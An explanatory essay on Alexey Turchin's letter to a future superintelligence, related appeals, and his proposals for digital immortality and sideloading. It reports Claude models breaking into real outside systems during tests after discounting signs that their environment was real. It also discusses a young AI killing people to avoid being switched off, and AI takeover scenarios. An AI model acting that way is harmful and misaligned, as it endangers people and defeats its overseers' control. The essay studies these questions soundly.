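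This is the most solid calculation in the letter, but it estimates the resources needed for a space station, not for preserving the Earth. Turchin concedes that keeping the whole planet would take more resources from an AI in its early stages than any other option, because the planet is a large share of the nearby material. An AI in a hurry to surround the Sun with solar collectors would probably take the Earth apart. He hopes it would mine the asteroids instead, where gravity is weaker, and keep the Earth as a rare source of information. Once an AI had colonised half the galaxy, the planet would be worth very little to it.

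He also concedes, more importantly, that a young AI's main reason to kill people is that they might switch it off, which he reckons would be a billion times worse for it than going without their atoms. The calculation about atoms therefore has little bearing on this early period, which he considers the most dangerous. He argues that attempting mass killing at that stage would provoke resistance, and that the AI could instead trade medicines and life extension for what it needs. An AI that still depends on human power stations would harm itself by killing their operators, and one that no longer depends on them may already be out of reach of human weapons. He thinks the interval in which an AI no longer needs people but is still vulnerable to them is very short or nonexistent. In the 2018 classification, which is less reassuring, young AIs use crude weapons because they are in a hurry.

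### The AI Elf

An acausal deal is an agreement between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. The best-known example is a threat, Roko's basilisk, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Turchin thinks the threat fails because hardly anyone acts on a remote and strange-sounding fear. He reverses it in his AI Elf deal, in which people build a superintelligence as soon and as safely as they can, and in return the AI is benevolent to them, whatever its final goal. Outside observers, such as aliens or the owners of a simulation, judge whether they can trust the AI by how it keeps the bargain.

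He compares the AI to a hitchhiker in a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if she expects him to pay once they reach town. Once there, the man has no selfish reason to pay. But a perceptive driver would leave behind a man who would refuse, so it is better to be the kind of person who pays.

The comparison works only if the driver can tell the two kinds of hitchhiker apart. AI developers cannot yet read an AI's long-term intentions, and they build AI for money, prestige and many other reasons unrelated to this bargain. An AI that planned to break the deal could therefore be built as easily as one that planned to keep it. Turchin argues that people at least choose which AI to build, so each particular AI owes its existence to them. But if they would have built it anyway, the AI gains nothing by being grateful.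 Only the outside observers could then enforce the deal, and nobody knows whether any exist.

The deal would also take a larger share of the AI's resources. Turchin asks for at least 0.001 of them, a thousand times the millionth he uses elsewhere, which by his own figures cuts the return from 5,000:1 to 5:1.

### Objections and replies

Turchin gives the letter about a 1 per cent chance of making an unsafe AI safer, without saying how he arrived at the figure. He does not expect the letter to influence an AI that wrongly believes itself benevolent, an AI designed to ignore Pascal's wagers, or an automated economy with no single mind to persuade. Elsewhere in the letter he writes that publishing it raises humanity's chance of survival by roughly 1 per cent. The two claims match only if an unsafe AI is certain to appear and to kill everyone unless the letter works. If the chance of that is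 50 per cent, the letter adds half a percentage point.

Donald Hobson, who commented on an early draft, raised the problem of an AI that values only the real world. If such an AI is in a simulation, nothing it does there matters to it, so it may as well act as if its world is real. Turchin replies that real observers, such as aliens or another AI, could also be judging it. He also suggests that its makers may be testing it before release, so that passing the test is its only way into the real world. This second reply gives the AI a reason to behave well, but only until its release, after which it could turn on its makers. Turchin answers that a simulation could deceive the AI about its age and power, so even an AI that seemed to rule a galaxy could not be sure the test was over.

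Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published some evidence on how AIs behave when they think their world is simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it described four security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company at first blamed this mistake, which had led Claude to take real targets for simulated ones. In September it judged the models more harshly, saying they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* adds that Claude Mythos 5's recklessness concerned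 Anthropic most.

Anthropic was not testing Turchin's idea, so these incidents are only indirect evidence about his letter. On either explanation, telling the models that they were in a simulation did not make them careful, and it may have given them an excuse not to be. But they were doing hacking exercises and had no reason to think anyone would reward them for restraint. So warning an AI that it may be in a simulation is probably not enough. The AI would also have to believe that the simulation tests its kindness.

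A LessWrong reader also objected that a tester would have no reason to leave hints, since an AI might learn to behave well only when it noticed them, which would ruin the test. Turchin replied that the hints must be subtle enough to create doubt without settling the question. Those in his letter include the equal apparent sizes of the Sun and Moon, and a meteorite that hit Russia on the day an unrelated asteroid passed close to the Earth. Coincidences like these are bound to happen in any world as large as ours, so they are very weak evidence. When pressed further, Turchin relied on Nelson's promise, which needs no hints.

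Another reader asked whether a rogue AI could run simulations of its own to make a friendly AI doubt its reality. Turchin agreed that it could, but thought that fooling a galaxy-sized AI would take the energy of a million galaxies, far more than keeping humanity alive would take. But a victorious rogue AI would need less energy to simulate its own younger self many times and let every copy kill people without punishment. A young AI would then have less reason to assume that its simulator was on humanity's side. The letter's best answer is that a friendly AI cares about people more than a rogue AI cares about a millionth of its resources, so it would devote more resources to simulations. If both sides kept trying to outdo each other, Turchin fears, rogue AIs might even torture people to gain a bargaining advantage.

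Survival on the AI's terms might not be worth having. Turchin describes a "minimal benevolence" that would prevent death and unbearable suffering, leave people free and give them roughly the present world without its worst features. Yet an AI could accept many of his arguments and offer much less. An AI that valued people as a source of information might need only a few milligrams of data storage, and one that valued them for trade with aliens would need only a small group on a space base. Turchin suggests that an AI determined to kill everyone should freeze or scan their brains so that it could reverse the decision later. He also argues that a paperclip maximiser would have little reason to torture anyone, but that wouldn't guarantee people a good life.

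### Turchin's claims about himself

Near the end of the letter, Turchin lists several statements about himself and declares that at least one is true. The list includes the claims that he is the only real player in a simulated world, that he is a messenger from its owners, and that he is the only source of the consciousness that keeps the universe in existence. He also claims to hold the key to infinite reward or punishment for any AI, and to know a secret that the AI can learn only by scanning his brain. He offers no evidence for any of this. One of his wishes is for the AI to resurrect him if he dies.

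Turchin says he makes his claims as a defense. If an AI takes improbable claims seriously because the stakes are high, a malicious person could control it by claiming special powers. Turchin trusts his own intentions, so he makes the claims first and declares all later "simulation prophets" to be frauds. He says he has to become a Russian hacker himself to stop Russian hackers from meddling with future AI.

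The danger he describes is real, but his remedy would not remove it. Anyone can publish the same claims, and an AI would have no more reason to believe the first person to make them than the second. If this part of the letter could persuade an AI, so could anyone else, including someone who wanted it to kill.

### Do texts about AI change how AI behaves?

All this assumes that what people write about AI can affect what an AI does. In 2017 that was a guess, but researchers have since tested it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much text about AI behaviour the training data contained. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. The later training that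 turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

The experiment supports Turchin's worry about the existing literature more than it supports his letter. Tice and colleagues changed the models with many examples, but one letter is a tiny part of a modern model's training text. The examples also shaped the models' habits during training, whereas Turchin wants to change the plans of an AI that already has goals. His letter might even do harm, since it describes at length an AI calculating whether to exterminate people. Turchin also mentions putting the desired bias directly into the training data, which is much closer to what the experiment tested.

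The letter may also not reach models at all. When a LessWrong reader wondered whether it was in the training data, someone gave ChatGPT the first few words of the title. ChatGPT made up the rest of the title and described an article about how people can be kind to future intelligences.

### Later letters, and a warning to aliens

The economist James Miller, the mathematician Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published their own appeal to a future superintelligence in 2023, citing Turchin throughout. They added that if an AI killed people and took their property, other AIs might be reluctant to trade with it, and that humanity's apparent helplessness might be a trap, like an army's pretended retreat. Readers complained that some passages sounded like blackmail. One feared that such appeals reduce the risk of extinction only by increasing the risk of lives full of suffering.

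Chakrabarti (2025) revised that appeal as *Epistle to the Successor*. It asks the AI to spare the Earth's living systems as well as its people, and tries to rely less on human interests. It also suggests that the AI might benefit from keeping minds that work differently from its own. Chakrabarti concedes that the AI will probably know the arguments already and be able to refute them, that the plea may simply reflect the human bias towards staying alive, and that the project is probably "quixotic".

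In November 2025 Miller and Turchin went further and proposed sending a radio message to aliens. It would warn them that the Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence, and tell them never to run code or build machines from instructions sent from here. It would also ask them to treat any AI according to how it had treated its creators. The message might protect the aliens, but its main purpose is to improve humanity's bargaining position with the AI. An AI that expected aliens to distrust it would gain less from seizing the Earth, and would have a reason to keep people alive as proof of its good character.

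On the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, one reader called the plan whimsical science fiction and said the money could save lives in Africa instead. Others doubted that a signal could carry so far, or thought that any nearby aliens would already know about Earth. Miller and Turchin also acknowledged that if people did build a safe AI, the plan might lead aliens to distrust everything it sent.

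The defence offered in the discussion was that the message can work even if nobody hears it. It is like shouting out of a window that a man named Jack is in the room and about to kill you, when neither you nor Jack knows whether there are police outside. The comparison is weakest on timing, since police could reach Jack in minutes. Miller and Turchin suggest aiming the message at the Andromeda galaxy, which is about 2.5 million light years away, so no reply could reach Earth for about 5 million years. A response that late might still matter to an AI with plans for the whole universe, but hardly to a young AI concerned with its immediate survival.

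## How does Turchin propose to preserve people or bring them back?

Turchin's immortality roadmap covers what a person can do to live until a friendly AI exists, or to leave it enough information for the kind of resurrection he asks for in his letter. In *Multilevel Strategy for Personal Immortality*, Turchin (2019) arranges the methods as fallbacks, like his plans against extinction. He uses "immortality" to mean a life with no fixed limit, not one that can never end.

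### Four plans against death

| Plan | What it assumes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A: slow ageing | Treatments improve faster than the person ages | Healthy habits add years, but no treatment stops ageing |
| B: cryonics | A frozen brain keeps the mind's information, and someone can later repair or scan it | Embryos have survived up to 24 years of freezing, but nobody has revived a person |
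| C: digital immortality | Records hold enough to rebuild a mind, and a friendly AI chooses to do so | Language models can roughly imitate a person |
| D: "quantum" or "big world" immortality | A copy always survives somewhere, and its survival counts as the person's own | Some indirect evidence for a very large universe |

In a passage that Boing Boing quotes in *scientist proposes new plan to resurrect the dead with a dyson sphere* (2021), Turchin describes plan A as a relay race from one life-extending method to the next. He thinks the methods known in 2019 could add 10 to 20 years at most. Even if ageing were cured, people would still die in accidents. If people kept the death rate of ten-year-old American girls, 0.000084 a year, he calculates that they would live 5,925 years on average. At a constant rate the average is one divided by the rate, or about 11,900 years, so his figure is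 about half what it should be. The error does not undermine his conclusion that only a mind that runs on a computer and has backups could last as long as civilisation.

Plan B is to store the brain at about −196°C after death. Chemicals prevent ice from forming, but they may be toxic to cells. By 2019 about 250 people were in storage. The best experimental support Turchin cites is a worm that kept a learned memory after freezing, but a worm's nervous system is far simpler than a human brain. He judges the chance of success to be around 10 per cent, but this is not a calculated figure. Maria Konovalenko, who presented the roadmap with him, wrote for IEET, a technology think tank, that plan D is "just hope or a bet" rather than really a plan.

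All four plans end with the person's mind uploaded to a computer in the care of a friendly AI. The fallbacks therefore protect against dying too early, but not against an AI that is hostile or is never built. In the discussion of the original *immortality roadmap*, a reader said that plan A could bring very long lives without strong AI. The reply was that life extension without AI, uploading or copies would give 1,000 years at most.

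### What to record, and how an AI would use it

Digital immortality means recording enough about a person for a future AI to reconstruct them. Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, combines constant passive recording, such as audio of conversations, with an active programme of eight days:

1. Collect existing papers, photographs and files.
2. Write a self-description.
3. Take psychological tests.
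4. Comment on one's stream of thought on video.
5. Interview friends.
6. Record brain waves.
7. Make art.
8. Describe an idealised version of oneself.

Turchin puts a person's conscious memory at about a gigabyte, which would take 70 years to type at 20 pages a day. He thinks 10 megabytes, or around 10,000 pages, could hold the essential part. To choose it, he looks for facts that are predictive, unique and valuable. Having two legs predicts a lot about a person, but an AI would assume it anyway. The exact minute an alarm clock rings may be unique and predictive, but it reveals almost nothing about character. Preferring Vermeer to Raphael is more informative, even though the choice seldom comes up. Turchin recommends art because he thinks it meets all three conditions.

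The AI would then have to solve an inverse problem, working back from results to their cause. The rule behind 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 is easy to guess, but a mind is harder to reconstruct. Turchin estimates that a full description of the brain's connections would take 10¹⁶ bytes, about 5,000 times as much as a record of everything a person says and does in 70 years. He therefore proposes that the AI look for any model that behaves as the person did, within a margin of error for ordinary forgetting and randomness, instead of trying to recover the brain itself.

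Some records would help the AI only indirectly. Turchin compares handwriting to a cryptographic hash, which can identify a file but not reproduce it. An AI could use a handwriting sample to reject wrong candidate reconstructions, but many different minds might pass the test, and they could differ in anything the records don't cover. Turchin partly accepts this, since he does not know how he would react to winning a million dollars and thinks several reactions would be compatible with being him.

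Turchin puts the odds of success at 1 in 64 by giving each of six conditions a probability of one half. Two concern identity: that a copy counts as the person, and that a slightly inaccurate copy still does. The others are that AI appears, that it is superintelligent, that it is benevolent and that it chooses to resurrect people. The estimate depends on how he divides the conditions. Treating "AI" and "superintelligent" as one condition would double the odds to 1 in 32. The last two conditions are also related, since a benevolent AI is more likely to choose to resurrect people. The data must also survive, which lowers the odds, but Turchin personally thinks the odds are better than 1 per cent.

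### Simulating the past, and an archive on the Moon

Most of the dead left no such records. In *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*, Turchin and Chernyakov suggest that an AI using much of the Sun's energy could simulate human history. It would recover a dead person's DNA, raise a simulated person in the same conditions and correct the result against surviving evidence. At the moment of death, it would move the person to some kind of afterlife. They expect the method to work best for people who lived recently, because uncertainty grows exponentially further back. The method is also morally troubling because the simulated people must be conscious for this to count as resurrection, and so would suffer history's wars and diseases again.

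The AI would fill gaps in its knowledge of a person with random data. Suppose it knows only that a man was called John S. and that his surname was Smith or Simpson. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the world, so a quantum random choice produces Smith in half the branches and Simpson in the other half. In a parallel world where the man really was Simpson, another AI makes the same choice and restores the missing half of Smith. Together, the two worlds restore as many Smiths as if each AI had known the right name. But a widow who wants her own husband back would almost certainly meet somebody else, because a single missing megabyte would leave 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible minds.

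Turchin and Denkenberger's Plan C against extinction is to leave records for a later civilisation. In *Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity's data on the Moon* (2018), they propose storing data and human DNA there for about 100 million years, with a beacon to attract attention. The DNA might bring back the species, but not any particular person. To save money, Turchin would add durable discs to spacecraft already going to the Moon, as the Arch Mission Foundation planned to do. Astrobotic, which builds Moon landers, reports that the foundation's first library of 30 million pages did not land successfully in 2019. Another company's data store reached the Moon in February 2024 on a lander that came down on its side, according to Astronomy's *How the Moon can save Earth*.

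*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) presents a similar archive as a way to help human survivors learn how the disaster happened. That purpose is easier to achieve because it doesn't require a new intelligent species to find the archive and take an interest in us.

### Sideloading

In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) describe a method that can be used before superintelligence exists. They give a language model a book-length description of a living person, who then corrects the results. The name comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a dying father makes a model of himself to help his son.

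Turchin and Sitelew sort the information by how much it affects everyday behaviour. Core facts, such as age and native language, go into the prompt, so the model considers all of them in every answer. Long-term memories go into a separate file that the software searches when needed. Old records of things the person has forgotten serve only as a source of new facts, and chat logs supply examples of style. Turchin recommends writing down at least 100 core facts and preferably 500. A missing core fact does more harm than a missing memory, because people forget things all the time.

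A standard set of instructions, the "prompt-loader", turns this material into a character. It starts by describing the model as a superintelligence with an IQ of at least 160, in the hope of getting better answers. About 30 rules cover how to gather relevant facts and reply in the person's manner. Besides speech, the model writes the character's thoughts, actions and surroundings, and rates its own confidence from 1 to 10. The scene is set on an ordinary day, when a friend gets in touch. Turchin found that in extreme situations, such as waking up after a resurrection, the character's behaviour depended more on the drama than on personality.

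He then questions the model and repairs its mistakes. If it gets a fact wrong, he adds facts. If its manner is wrong, he adds a rule such as "be less rude" or puts another expression on the list of banned words. If the answer is badly organised, he edits the loader. He can do several rounds a day.

After about a month, Turchin estimated that his own sideload was 70 per cent correct on facts and 20 per cent accurate in "vibe", meaning style and personality. He put its brilliant insights near zero and its level of detail at 10 per cent. None of these figures comes from an independent test:

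- For facts, he asked standard questions about his schooling, his friends and particular years. He knew what to expect and had already written down many of the answers.
- For vibe, he suggests using independent judges but reports no results from any.
- For insights, he asked for an interesting tweet. Most were banal, and when he posted them nobody responded.
- For detail, he divided the roughly 1,000 pages he had written by the 10,000 he thought he could write, a total he guessed from the length of famous memoirs.

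The model also made him more vulgar than he is, apparently because it fell back on stereotypes about his age and nationality.

### The model of Igor Kiriluk

In 2026 Turchin tried the method on Igor Kiriluk, a Russian scientist and transhumanist who had organised Moscow's first effective altruism meetup. Kiriluk had died in 2022, so he could not correct the result. The company KrioRus preserved his brain. Turchin assembled about 4,000 pages, mainly private messages and scientific writing, along with memories and recordings from Kiriluk's mother. Kiriluk had kept no diary, whereas Turchin's own sideload drew on 15 years of diaries.

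Turchin told the programming tool Claude Code to play Kiriluk as an agent, and it built a system of about 31,000 lines of code. Each message passes through more than 25 subagents, small programs that do separate jobs such as loading memories, searching the records, choosing a mood, simulating bodily sensations or deciding whether the character wants to change the subject. Claude plans the reply, Google's Gemini drafts it and Claude edits the draft. The system uses both models because Claude alone wrote too neatly and Gemini alone drifted out of character. Another subagent draws Kiriluk in a virtual garden, with a cat that his mother requested. The system starts itself again every half hour and considers what to do next.

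Memory was the biggest problem. When someone told an early version that one of its articles had already been published, its replies acknowledged this but later returned to the need to finish the article. A list of current facts that overrides older records was meant to fix this, but the model still forgets things and gets stuck in loops about Kiriluk's unfinished doctorate. Replies take three to five minutes, and Turchin has to correct errors by hand every day. A close friend of Kiriluk's praised the model's style, slang and range of interests. Other people disliked it, often because of their beliefs about consciousness or religion.

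Kiriluk's mother, who holds the rights to his data, gave permission. Turchin also relies on "counterfactual" consent, his guess that Kiriluk would have agreed. A committed transhumanist plausibly would, but someone can want to live again without wanting an unreliable model to speak for them. One commenter was uneasy that Kiriluk's mother treats the model as her son. Turchin replied that he had expected a strong emotional reaction and did not consider it bad in itself.

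### Does the model predict the person?

Recognition by friends is a weak test of accuracy. Turchin compares sideloading with an earlier experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Ordinary readers could not tell its answers from Dennett's, but experts did better than chance. Turchin and Sitelew's paper also ends with plausible-sounding criticisms that an AI wrote under the names of real people, including the economist Robin Hanson, which are not evidence of what those people think.

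Accuracy matters most for the use that Turchin and Sitelew propose in AI safety. They suggest making many sideloads of safety researchers to speed up their work. Turchin adds that a good model of a person could be the core of a safe AI, where it would apply human values and check what the rest of the system does. But a model of a safety researcher would need the researcher's judgement, not just their way of talking. It would also need original ideas, and Turchin's own sideload scored near zero on originality. Turchin and Sitelew quote Yudkowsky's warning that good behaviour does not prove that a system has the right goals. A sideload may also miss faults in the AI it is checking if its underlying language model shares them, whoever it is imitating.

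### Is it conscious?

A commenter compared the model to the novelist Balzac describing a grieving character. Balzac could write convincingly about grief without feeling much of it, and a language model probably learns an even simpler way to produce the same words. The commenter added that a real brain upload could end up the same way if engineers simplified it until only the words "that hurts" remained.

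Turchin agrees that current models lack human experience and that their reports of emotion prove nothing. He argues that the person talking to the model "donates" feeling to it through empathy, as Flaubert reportedly felt ill while writing Emma Bovary's death. On that account, however, the feeling belongs to the human. Still, he insists that people who call a cheerful sideload almost a copy of someone cannot dismiss it as a mere program when it seems to suffer.

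The same doubt applies to a sideload's consent. When Turchin asked his sideload whether it would continue the experiments if it were a digital copy, it agreed on the first attempt. Another critic rejected such consent altogether because anyone can adjust a model or regenerate its answer until it agrees.

### Is it the same person?

Turchin distinguishes informational identity, which is how similar two minds are, from observer identity, which is whether the original person would go on experiencing life as the copy. Parfit called these qualitative and numerical identity. Turchin's strict test of informational identity allows no more change than a night's sleep causes, which he estimates at about 0.1 per cent of a person's data. His milder test allows the loss of a year's experiences if core information, such as the person's name, language and family, is mostly intact. His sideload falls far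 short of the strict test.

Defining identity by similarity also has a problem, because small differences add up. If 0.1 per cent of what remains of a person disappears each night, only 37 per cent is left after 1,000 nights. A series of copies could each pass the strict test against the one before and still end with someone very different. Two copies could also pass on the same day and then lead separate lives, and they cannot both be the original. Turchin answers that continuity of consciousness has the same problem with duplicates, since two later minds could both be continuous with one earlier mind. Anaesthesia also interrupts continuity, and nobody thinks the patient has died. These points weaken the rival theory but don't show that similarity is enough.

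His main response is to save as much as possible and leave the question to a future AI. He compares this to a condemned prisoner trying a strange escape plan with a 1 per cent chance of success, as any prisoner surely would. That is a fair argument for cheap recording, but if observer identity depends on the living brain, even perfect records would produce only a different person who convincingly resembles the original. Turchin and Chernyakov therefore also suggest preserving a piece of brain tissue, in case it carries something that records cannot capture. Turchin accepts that his present sideload "is not me" in this deeper sense.

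Some people fear that a hostile AI will use their records to recreate and torture them. Turchin replies that refusing to be copied will stop only benevolent AIs. He adds that fewer than 100 facts might be enough to recreate a person in pain, so deleting data offers little protection. He would rather make many happy copies, so that he is less likely to find himself one of the unhappy ones. A critic doubted that most copies would be happy, given that people already treat AI characters as playthings. The critic also thought it made no difference whose copy was suffering, since extra happy copies would not make the others suffer any less.

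### Surviving in other branches

Plan D relies even more heavily on a theory of identity. According to *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018), it works only if the universe contains a copy of the person who survives every fatal situation, and if that copy's survival is enough for the person to survive. In quantum immortality, the copies come from the branching of many worlds. In big world immortality, they exist because a vast universe eventually repeats every possible mind. If identity requires causal continuity, only the quantum version can work.

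Turchin pairs three theories of the universe with three theories of identity and finds that some form of immortality follows in six of the nine combinations. He admits that such numbers are arbitrary and settles on a 50 per cent chance. Three of the six combinations depend on open individualism, the view that all conscious beings are fundamentally the same. Without that view, immortality follows in three of the six remaining combinations.

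The main objection, which Mallah and Almond have made in different forms, is that the surviving branches shrink in total weight, or "measure". After ten dangers that each kill half the time, the surviving branches have 1/1,024 of the original measure, and existing in so small a share of the world may be close to not existing.

Turchin's answer relies on the continuity of experience. He defines death as a last moment of experience. If every moment is followed by another in some branch, however little weight that branch has, no moment is the last. This may satisfy someone who cares only about their own future experiences, but Turchin concedes that a mother also has reason to care about the branches in which her child has lost her.

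His second answer is that as a dying mind loses memories, it becomes identical to other minds that differed only in what it has forgotten. Each lost bit doubles its measure, so losing 1,000 bits multiplies it by about 10³⁰¹. This implies that people could increase their measure by destroying their own memories, which Turchin himself calls absurd. He also thinks this merging may work only in the big world version.

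Survival of this kind could be terrible. The philosopher David Lewis warned that people would live on in an ever more damaged state. Turchin therefore treats the theory as a strong argument against suicide and a reason to sign up for cryonics. Suppose cryonics has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, and the chance of living naturally until 2100 is one in a million. Cryonics then accounts for about 99.9 per cent of the branches in which the person is alive in 2100. Assuming a 50 per cent chance that the theory is true, Turchin raises the person's own chance of waking from cryonics from 0.1 to about 50 per cent, but only because the calculation ignores the branches in which the person stays dead. Relatives would still see the procedure fail 999 times in 1,000, so Turchin advises anyone who also wants their friends to survive to invest in improving cryonics.
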